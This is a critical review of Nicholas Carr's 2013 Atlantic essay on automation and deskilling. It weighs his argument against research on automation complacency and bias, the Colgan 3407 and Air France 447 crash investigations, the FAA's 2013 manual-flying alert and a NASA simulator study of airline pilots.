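# Nicholas Carr's "All Can Be Lost" (2013): automation, pilots' skills and the evidence

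## What the essay argued and the research on attention behind it

The Atlantic published Nicholas Carr's essay *All Can Be Lost* in November 2013. Carr argues that people who hand work to computers pay less attention to it and in time become worse at doing it, and that the damage comes to light when the computer fails. He begins with two airline crashes in 2009 and a 2013 alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, with the autopilot off. He then extends the argument to accountants, Inuit hunters and anyone who follows a GPS.

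Carr is an American technology writer and a former executive editor of the Harvard Business Review. He had already made a related complaint about the internet in his book The Shallows, which the London Review of Books, in *Smarter, Happier, More Productive*, traced back to his 2008 Atlantic cover story, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" In February 2014, the German monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik published Karl D. Bredthauer's translation of the automation essay as *Die Herrschaft der Maschinen* ("The Rule of the Machines"). Carr developed the essay's argument at length in his book The Glass Cage (2014).

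### The argument

Carr disputes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's claim that civilization advances as people learn to do more of their important work without thinking. On that view, every chore given to a machine frees somebody for a harder and better one. Carr grants that this fits the steam loom and the mechanical calculator, which took over narrow, repetitive jobs. But software now does some of the observing and judging too, and the person may have little left to do except enter data and watch for faults. On a typical passenger flight, he writes, a pilot holds the controls for a total of three minutes.

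Carr begins by rejecting what scholars of automation call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. He argues that a labour-saving device changes the whole task, including the attitudes and skills of the people who still have a part in it. A 2026 paper on eye movements during supervisory work, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, still uses the phrase and describes operators turning from active controllers into passive supervisors. When the machine fails, these supervisors may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

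Carr argues that this change of role has two effects. People who only watch stop paying attention, and without practice they suffer deskilling, losing a skill or never acquiring it because a machine does the work that would exercise it. He connects deskilling to the generation effect, the finding that people remember better what they produce themselves than what they only read. Sooner or later a situation arises that the machine's designers did not foresee, and somebody inattentive and out of practice has to take over. Attention can drift within minutes, but an expert's skill presumably takes months or years to fade, so evidence of lost attention is not evidence of lost skill.

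Carr also thinks automation deprives people of understanding, even if it never causes an accident. "Knowing demands doing", he writes. He argues that people come to understand the world by struggling with it, and a tool that delivers the result removes the struggle. This is a claim about what makes a life go well, so accident statistics could not settle it.

Carr offers some remedies, which he credits to psychologists. Software can return control to the operator at frequent but irregular intervals, so that people stay ready to take command. Designers can limit what the machine does, so that the human keeps some demanding work, or they can have the program make users repeat difficult tasks. Aviation researchers had been discussing something like the first idea for years under the name "adaptive automation", in which the machine's share of the work shifts during operation. In *Effects of Shifts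 in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report from the early 1990s, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues presented it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

Carr does not expect the remedies to catch on. He argues that learning is inefficient, that businesses seeking productivity will rarely pay for inefficiency, and that individuals also choose the program that makes their work easier. This reasoning applies better to word processors than to airliners, because regulators already require airlines to pay for a good deal of training that brings in no immediate revenue.

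### Complacency and bias

The essay's psychological argument relies on two concepts. Automation complacency occurs when people pay less attention because they assume the machine will work and handle any problem. Automation bias occurs when people give a machine's output too much weight, so they ignore contrary evidence or don't look for it.

Complacency occurs when, for example, an autopilot has held the correct speed for hours, the crew stop checking the airspeed, and nobody notices when it falls. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment on bias, in which pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but programmed the alerting system to announce a fire that did not exist. Virtually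 all of the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Those two cases distinguish bias from complacency clearly, but others do so less clearly. Carr calls it bias when radiologists skim the parts of a mammogram that the software hasn't highlighted, and complacency when writers proofread less carefully with a spell-checker running. In both cases, people look less carefully at whatever the software hasn't flagged. Researchers have also had difficulty separating the two.

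### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the basic structure of Carr's argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper published thirty years before his essay. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators oversee continuous industrial processes, and takes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect.

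She starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

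Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. When the operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the task calls for more skill than usual.

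It also requires knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same problem arises in the short term. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before taking charge to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

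Operators must also monitor the automated system, but studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and someone must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking operators to check that a computer is working properly when it was installed because it does the job better than they do. Her final irony is that the systems that least often need a human may need the greatest investment in training, because the human gets so little practice at work.

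Carr reports the core of this fairly, but he cuts one sentence short. He quotes Bainbridge's remark that it is "humanly impossible" to watch for rare faults. Her full sentence argues for one more piece of automation, an alarm system with sound signals, to do that task.

Bainbridge's paper recommended that operators have hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where managers would laugh at that suggestion. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. She also cited a finding that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot than without it. One of her cautions counts against Carr's first remedy, which is for the machine to hand back control at irregular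 moments. Operators need time to change from monitoring to controlling, so each handover produces a small version of the problem it is meant to solve.

Later reviewers have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation*, a review written thirty years on, concludes that the ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Strauch (2017) subtitled a reassessment of her paper "Still Unresolved After All These Years".

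### Two experiments

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

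After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so predictability may be enough to make people less vigilant, even without a good record. People who had nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

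Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design and error rates. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

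The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it gave no prompt for, while those without it missed 3%. Participants with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The averages per participant were as follows.

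| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with no aid failure: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce: missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 wrong instructions: followed | 3.92 | not applicable |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The bottom row shows that the aided group did better over the whole session. Skitka and colleagues state in their abstract that people without the aid out-performed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. With the aid, people gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve. If those rates held at every level of reliability, and every event mattered equally, the aid would be worth having as long as it was right about four times in five. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*,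 a 2025 paper, cites earlier work that put the threshold slightly lower, at 70 to 75%. But events in a cockpit do not matter equally, since a crew could do better on a hundred radio calls and still lose the aircraft by missing one warning.

Carr attributes automation bias to trust so strong that people discount their own eyes and ears. Skitka's student participants did not trust their aid that much. On average, they estimated that it was 81% reliable in announcing events, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the reliability of its instructions by about as much, but still followed most of the wrong ones. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, other experiments also show that people often underestimate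 an imperfect aid but use it anyway, because doing so saves mental effort for other tasks.

### Attention as a limited supply

Carr takes his statement that automation changes human activity from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review that gives attention a central role in both complacency and bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Their attention is limited, and they give it to the tasks that seem to need it. Bias, on this account, depends partly on the same process, because someone attending to other tasks does not check the machine's advice against the instruments. This overlap is why the cases of the radiologist and the proofreader were hard to tell apart.

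In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with nothing else to do monitored well, at least in half-hour sessions, while busy people missed failures. Carr's essay instead describes passive watchers with wandering minds, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge used does concern people with too little to do. The experiment suggests that airlines should look at the busy parts of a flight as well as the long quiet ones. It also makes complacency look less like a vice, since shifting attention from a machine that usually works to a task that will go wrong if neglected is sensible until the machine fails.

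Recent work supports the general pattern. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 paper on simulated air traffic control, summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As machines take on more of a task, especially as they move from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people become less aware of the situation and perform worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees, the harder they fall". Skitka's table shows the same pattern on a small scale.

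Much of the new evidence comes from driving. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people driving for themselves, and overestimated their own readiness to respond. *How Can I Trust You?* describes a driving-simulator experiment in which trust fell after the automation failed, but was rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. A failure may therefore not keep people wary of automation for long, although trust is not the same as monitoring. On the railways, *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) presents its behavioural results as a direct illustration of Bainbridge's irony. Because it studies fatigue, it is more relevant to bored supervisors than to busy ones.

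### From student volunteers to airline crews

Skitka's experiment, in which undergraduates performed a simulated task, can show that an automated aid causes errors, because both groups faced the same events with the same gauges and the group with the aid missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce. It cannot show how often airline pilots make such errors. The students had two five-minute practice runs and took part for course credit. Their aid also failed twelve times in a little over an hour, which no airline would tolerate from an autopilot. Pilots might make such errors more or less often than the students did. Training and responsibility ought to make pilots more careful, but automation that hardly ever fails gives them fewer reminders to be careful.

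The study of the false fire alert is partly useful here because it tested pilots. It shows that they make the error, but it had no comparison group without the alerting system, so it doesn't show how much the automation adds. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with a comparison, in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

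Skitka tested whether working in pairs, as airline pilots do, helps people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs did no better. A reminder to verify, shown with every instruction from the aid, made no difference either. Teaching people about the two kinds of error cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Skitka reports that bias also persisted in a companion study with pilots working in pairs.

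All these experiments concern attention. A session of an hour or two is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the experiments cannot show whether pilots who rely on the autopilot also forget how to fly.

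## The two crashes of 2009: Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447

Carr opens his essay with two airliners that crashed within four months of each other after their pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. He presents both crashes as signs that automation erodes pilots' skill. The official investigations, completed before he wrote, give a more complicated picture, particularly of what skills these pilots had to begin with.

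Both aircraft stalled. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, passes a critical value. Air then stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the wing loses lift. The angle grows as an aircraft slows, because the aircraft has to hold its nose higher to stay level. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The Colgan aircraft, like many airliners, had a stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column as a stall approaches. It also had a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to lower the nose if the aircraft stalls anyway. On the Air France Airbus, which pilots fly with a small sidestick, the warning is a synthetic voice calling "Stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound.

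### Colgan Air 3407

Flight 3407 was a Bombardier Q400 turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo on the night of 12 February 2009. Captain Marvin Renslow was flying and First Officer Rebecca Shaw was monitoring. In *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

The crew planned to land at 118 knots. They had noticed a lot of ice, and a cockpit switch was set for icing, which makes the stick shaker go off at a higher speed than usual. They should therefore have flown the approach about 20 knots faster, but neither pilot allowed for it. At 22:14:30 the aircraft levelled off at 2,300 feet, flying on autopilot at about 180 knots. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a short account of the accident, it had been too high and too fast and needed to slow down. Just after 22:16 the captain reduced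 power almost to idle.

| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:16:06 | about 180 | The first officer lowers the landing gear |
| 22:16:21 | about 145 | The first officer confirms that the gear is down |
| 22:16:27 | 131 | The stick shaker starts and the autopilot disconnects |
| 22:16:34 | about 100 | The stick pusher activates for the first time |

The aircraft had not stalled when the shaker started. Its wings were level, and it was still 13 knots above the crew's intended landing speed. But the captain pulled back on the control column within half a second, which stalled the wing. He added power, though less than the procedure required. The aircraft rolled 45 degrees to the left and then 105 degrees to the right. The stick pusher activated three times, and each time he pulled against it, with an initial force of 80 pounds. Meanwhile, the first officer raised the flaps without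 being told to, further reducing lift. The recording ended 27 seconds after the shaker started. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person in the house the aircraft hit.

Carr is right about the central fact, that the captain reacted quickly, did the wrong thing and caused the stall. He also quotes the investigators' phrase "startle and confusion" fairly. But he leaves the impression that the two pilots had little to do until the software failed. The Q400 had no autothrottle, so the captain was controlling engine power by hand, and the aircraft slowed because he reduced the power and didn't restore it. The autopilot worked as designed, disconnecting when the stick shaker activated.

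The autopilot may still have helped to hide the problem. As the speed fell, it held the altitude and trimmed the nose upwards. A pilot flying by hand would have had to pull harder and harder on the column to stay level, and might have wondered why. Bainbridge had warned that automatic controllers can hide a growing fault by compensating for it.

The pilots could also see the problem on their displays, where a marker showing the lowest safe speed rose towards the aircraft's actual speed for 18 seconds before the shaker started. The NTSB found that neither pilot responded to the marker and called this a significant breakdown in monitoring. It could not establish why the captain missed it. The first officer was lowering the gear, acknowledging a radio frequency, signalling to the cabin crew and moving the flaps, tasks that drew her eyes away from the airspeed display. She resembles the busy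 participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues more than Carr's idle watchers. The investigators also criticised the display for having no amber band to show that the speed was nearing the limit, and thought that an earlier audible alert might have prompted the crew to act. The Washington Examiner's review, *Automation Nation*, emphasises these missed cues, which fit Carr's argument about attention better than the captain's pull on the column fits his argument about skill.

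Even so, it is hard to blame the autopilot for the lapse, because another Colgan crew later made much the same mistake with the autopilot off. While approaching Burlington, Vermont, at night, they forgot the position of the same switch and did not anticipate the stick shaker. The captain was looking for the runway and the first officer was running a checklist. When the shaker started, the captain responded correctly by pushing the column forward and applying full power, and it stopped. This comparison rests on only one case.

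Fatigue may have contributed to the Buffalo crash too. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle, sleeping on cargo flights, and reached Newark at 06:23 that morning. Nobody established where the captain had spent the night, but he logged into the company's computer system at 03:10, and a colleague later saw him asleep in the crew room. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not determine how much this contributed to their mistakes.

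### What the captain had learned

Carr's most serious omission is the NTSB's twenty-ninth finding, that the captain had not built "a good foundation of attitude instrument flying skills" in his early years as a pilot. Pilots use these skills to control an aircraft by its instruments when they can't see anything useful outside. In the same finding, the NTSB said that nobody had adequately addressed his later weaknesses in basic aircraft control.

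His difficulties began in 1991, when he failed his first flight test for an instrument rating in a single-engined Piper. He also failed his first attempts at a commercial certificate in 2002 and a multi-engine certificate in 2004, when the examiner required him to repeat the whole flight portion. At a training academy he received two unsatisfactory grades in the simulator for approaches to a stall in the landing configuration, a situation very close to the one he later faced at Buffalo. He failed further checks at Colgan in 2006 and 2007. He passed each time after more training. A single failure means little, since more than a quarter of applicants for an original commercial certificate failed in 2008, but his repeated failures are harder to dismiss.

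The NTSB did find that the captain had relied heavily on the autopilot to stabilise the aircraft, and that this might have contributed to his poor performance. But Carr argues that automation causes pilots' skills to weaken, and this captain's weakness came first. His reliance on the autopilot looks at least partly like a way of coping with it. The autopilot may then have kept him from improving, but his record does not show a good pilot getting worse. Investigators thought that his command of his previous aircraft, the Saab 340, had been improving in 2008.

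Both pilots had practised approaches to a stall several times at Colgan, with no recorded problems, yet the captain did the opposite of what he had practised when the real warning surprised him. In training, the pilots knew that the warning was coming, the autopilot did not disconnect, and they never practised a full stall. The investigators could not establish that the captain had ever seen a stick pusher demonstrated on the Q400. The NTSB concluded that the training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall, and recommended exercises with full, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disconnects.

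### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, describes what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At about 02:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Pierre-Cédric Bonin, in the right-hand seat, was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the A330 and its sister type. The co-pilot on the left had more than twice as many hours. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet.

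An A330 measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them from the inside, and the measured speeds fell and no longer matched. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control then disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched their rules for translating the pilot's stick movements from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, the pilot loses this protection and has only the stall warning.

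The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05. Bonin took control and corrected a roll to the right, moving the stick almost from stop to stop. He also pulled the nose up, and it reached 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The stall warning sounded briefly. "We've lost the speeds", the other co-pilot said at 02:10:16. He noticed the climb and told Bonin several times to descend. Bonin lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

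At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it then or later. Bonin applied full power and pulled back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was back at 35,000 feet, descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 02:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up.

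The stall warning became misleading during the fall. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When Bonin pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped again. By then the aircraft was probably beyond saving, but the on-and-off warning made it harder for the captain to work out what was wrong.

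The BEA could not establish why Bonin kept pulling up in the first minute. It thought he might have feared flying too fast, since he reduced thrust, later tried to extend the speedbrakes and said he had the impression of speed. The flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control inputs to make, probably also influenced him. Its bars vanished and reappeared several times, and just before the long stall warning they reappeared with a command to climb. If Bonin followed them and disregarded the warning, that was closer to automation bias than to deskilling.

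### Carr's version of the Air France crash

Carr writes that Bonin went on slowing the aircraft after the speed sensors had recovered and given the crew accurate numbers. But the displays recovered at different times. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, while Bonin's may have been wrong for as long as 61. His colleague, trying to help, had switched it to another data source, which prolonged the fault. By the time Bonin had a valid speed, the stall warning had been sounding for about 15 seconds.

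Carr also writes, as Wise does in *How Panic Doomed an Airliner*, that the jet would probably have righted itself if Bonin had let go of the control. This is plausible for the first few seconds. Even in alternate law, the A330 roughly holds its flight path when the pilot makes no pitch input, so gentle roll corrections, with the thrust restored, would probably have kept the aircraft near its cruising altitude until the airspeed readings returned.

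But Carr applies the claim to the period after the stall, where the BEA's analysis contradicts it. In alternate law the A330 has no natural tendency to lower its nose as it slows, so with too little thrust it would eventually stall even if nobody touched the stick. Once the long warning had been sounding for nine seconds, only a nose-down input could have brought the aircraft back within its limits. After that, the investigators wrote, holding the stick either back or in neutral made matters worse. The adjustable tailplane had also moved to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there. By 02:12 even a determined crew that understood the situation could only "perhaps" have recovered.

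### Training, design and the courts

The BEA's explanation of the crash covers much more than Bonin's handling of the aircraft. Neither co-pilot had any high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised that procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but at lower altitude and without the stream of messages that appeared on the night of the crash. None of those messages indicated that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. No display showed the angle of attack. Each pilot had his own sidestick, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his.

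The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators already knew that these probes could ice up, and Air France had started to replace them. In earlier cases crews had failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. The industry considered the risk under control because none of those flights had strayed far from its path. The BEA concluded that other crews might well fail to react to the first brief warning, as Bonin had.

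French courts have since disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, having found negligence but no certain causal link with the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them. It treated the pilots' actions as part of a "causal chain", and on that view a pilot's mistake does not by itself clear the companies whose failures came before it. The companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, which reviews points of law without rehearing the facts. These rulings came after Carr's essay, but the BEA had published its findings on training and displays in 2012, the year before it.

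### Skills lost and skills never taught

The Air France crash is a fairly good example of deskilling in which pilots never acquire a skill, rather than losing one. Autopilots fly airliners at cruising altitude, so pilots get no practice flying by hand there, and the BEA found that training did not make up for this. Nobody had taught Bonin to hand-fly an A330 at 35,000 feet in alternate law. More hand flying on ordinary approaches, which is roughly what Carr wants, would have given him more practice with the controls, but it would not have shown him how little margin he had at that height.

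Both Bonin and Renslow, however, had learned basic stall recovery. Bonin had held a glider pilot's licence since 2001. He had last practised stalls in a simulator when he qualified on the smaller A320 in 2004, so the skill may well have faded. In the three months before the crash he flew 191 hours but made only eight take-offs and seven landings. The BEA also cites an internal Air France study which found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities and described a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge. This is the best support for Carr in either investigation, but it doesn't establish that automation caused the decline, or that Bonin would have reacted better to the same shock five years earlier.

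The pilots who lost their airspeed readings in earlier incidents are also a problem for Carr's argument, because they too depended on autopilots but kept their aircraft close to the intended path. Reliance on automation may have made a crash more likely for every crew, but it does not explain why the Air France crew lost control and the others did not. Two accidents, which Carr chose because the pilots failed, cannot show how common such failures are or whether they are becoming more common. To find out, researchers would have to test ordinary pilots and compare those who regularly fly by hand with those who seldom do.

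## The 2013 safety alert and tests of pilots' manual skills

Carr supports his claim that ordinary pilots are losing their skills with quotes from worried experts, an FAA alert and one number, the three minutes that a pilot supposedly spends holding the controls. He doesn't cite any tests of how well pilots fly, though researchers had published some by 2013 and have published more since.

### The safety alert

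Carr cites SAFO 13002, *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page Safety Alert for Operators dated 4 January 2013. The FAA uses these alerts to recommend action to airlines without requiring it. In this one, the FAA wrote that a recent analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had "identified an increase in manual handling errors". It gave no figures, so readers can't tell how large the increase was, how many years it covered, or whether the pilots who relied most on automation made most of the errors.

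The FAA then explained how automation might be responsible. It wrote that continuous use of the autopilot and automatic thrust does not reinforce manual flying skills and "could lead to degradation" in how quickly a pilot can recover the aircraft from a dangerous situation, such as a stall. The FAA was right to be tentative, because a rise in errors does not by itself identify the cause.

The FAA asked airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload is low and when they are outside the airspace above 29,000 feet where aircraft may be as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically. Long-haul airliners cruise in that airspace, so a crew following this advice would get no practice, except in a simulator, in the conditions that the Air France pilots failed to handle. The FAA also wanted pilots to know when to use the automation, for example when they are busy or when a procedure requires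 the autopilot.

Carr correctly writes that the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots do more manual flying. He adds that, according to the agency, overreliance on automation "could put planes and passengers at risk". The FAA referred more narrowly to pilots' ability to recover the aircraft, though a risk to passengers can reasonably be inferred from that. The FAA also credited automated systems with improving safety. Carr doesn't report this, but he makes the same point himself.

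He also doesn't mention that airlines were free to ignore the alert. The FAA's web page *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* calls these notices "an information tool", and the header of a recent one, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Record* (2026), states that compliance is "voluntary only". The NTSB had criticised this arrangement in its Colgan report, three years before the alert Carr cites. Finding 44 was that safety alerts were not an effective way to pass on critical information, because the FAA did not require anyone to oversee or document an airline's response.

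### Three minutes at the controls

Carr gives no source for his three-minute figure. It probably comes from an Associated Press (2011) story, which some newspapers ran as *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill*. Carr quotes the airline captain Rory Kay from an interview with the same agency that year. According to the story, pilots use automated systems "for all but about three minutes of a flight: the takeoff and landing", but the sentence doesn't attribute the figure to any study or expert.

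The number appeared again in 2015, when Missy Cummings, an automation researcher, told CNN that pilots spend only three minutes per flight flying the plane. Patrick Smith, an airline pilot who flies the Boeing 767, objected in *Pilotless Planes?* (2015), on his website Ask the Pilot. He conceded that pilots steer by hand for a fairly small part of the flight, though he put it at more than three minutes. His main complaint was about the word "flying", since pilots still decide what the autopilot should do. He gave the example of a descent from 25,000 to 7,000 feet, in which the pilot enters the new altitude, chooses a descent mode, changes to another mode to slow down before 10,000 feet, adjusts the rate of descent and perhaps raises the spoilers on the wings.

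The FAA has since partly supported both men. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory circular (guidance for airlines), states that the pilot flying is controlling the airplane whether or not the automation is on. But it also reports that pilots fly by hand for only a small portion of total flight time, usually just takeoff and landing, without giving a number of minutes. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites senior FAA officials as saying that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. The officials admitted that no industry-wide analysis had validated this estimate. On a one-hour flight, the estimate would leave six minutes of hand flying, twice Carr's figure.

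Carr's number is therefore unreliable, although he is right that pilots fly by hand for little of the flight. The concern about deskilling remains despite Smith's objection, because choosing a descent mode gives a pilot no practice at holding a speed with the control column. But the objection does suggest that pilots may keep using other skills, such as planning ahead and knowing where the aircraft is, as long as they follow what the automation is doing.

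### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of skill. The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and put them in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot did all the flying. A second pilot, working with the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but did not help with problems.

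The pilots first flew with the autopilot on, then by hand, both with the flight director and without it. Without it, they worked from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. The researchers recorded an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. Pilots made few course errors and had the most trouble with speed.

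| Assigned speeds missed by more than 10 knots | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Approach | not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach | not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

The differences during arrival and approach were not statistically significant. The one clear difference was in the missed approach, a busy manoeuvre in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. Pilots flying it on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its odds ratio of 9 fits the table.) Only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

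Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft were mostly intact. This seems a fair description of how the pilots performed, but the study can't rule out some decline, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown with less automation.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which all had learned to do but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots often lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the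 minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without such an error.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. In one test, which resembled the Air France emergency, every airspeed display in the cockpit gave a false reading. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which Renslow and Bonin had failed to do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, while the others set it off between four and 13 times as they tried to understand their instruments. Nearly all of these pilots still had the basic reaction, at least in a simulator session where they knew they were being tested, but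 many couldn't quickly work out what was wrong. Pilots who said their airlines gave them practice with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because they practised only a few familiar faults.

This division between skills fits an older experiment, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their control skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require stopping to think.

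### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. With the autopilot on, 20.0% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. That share fell to 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw data. This supports Carr's claim that people who only supervise a machine let their attention drift.

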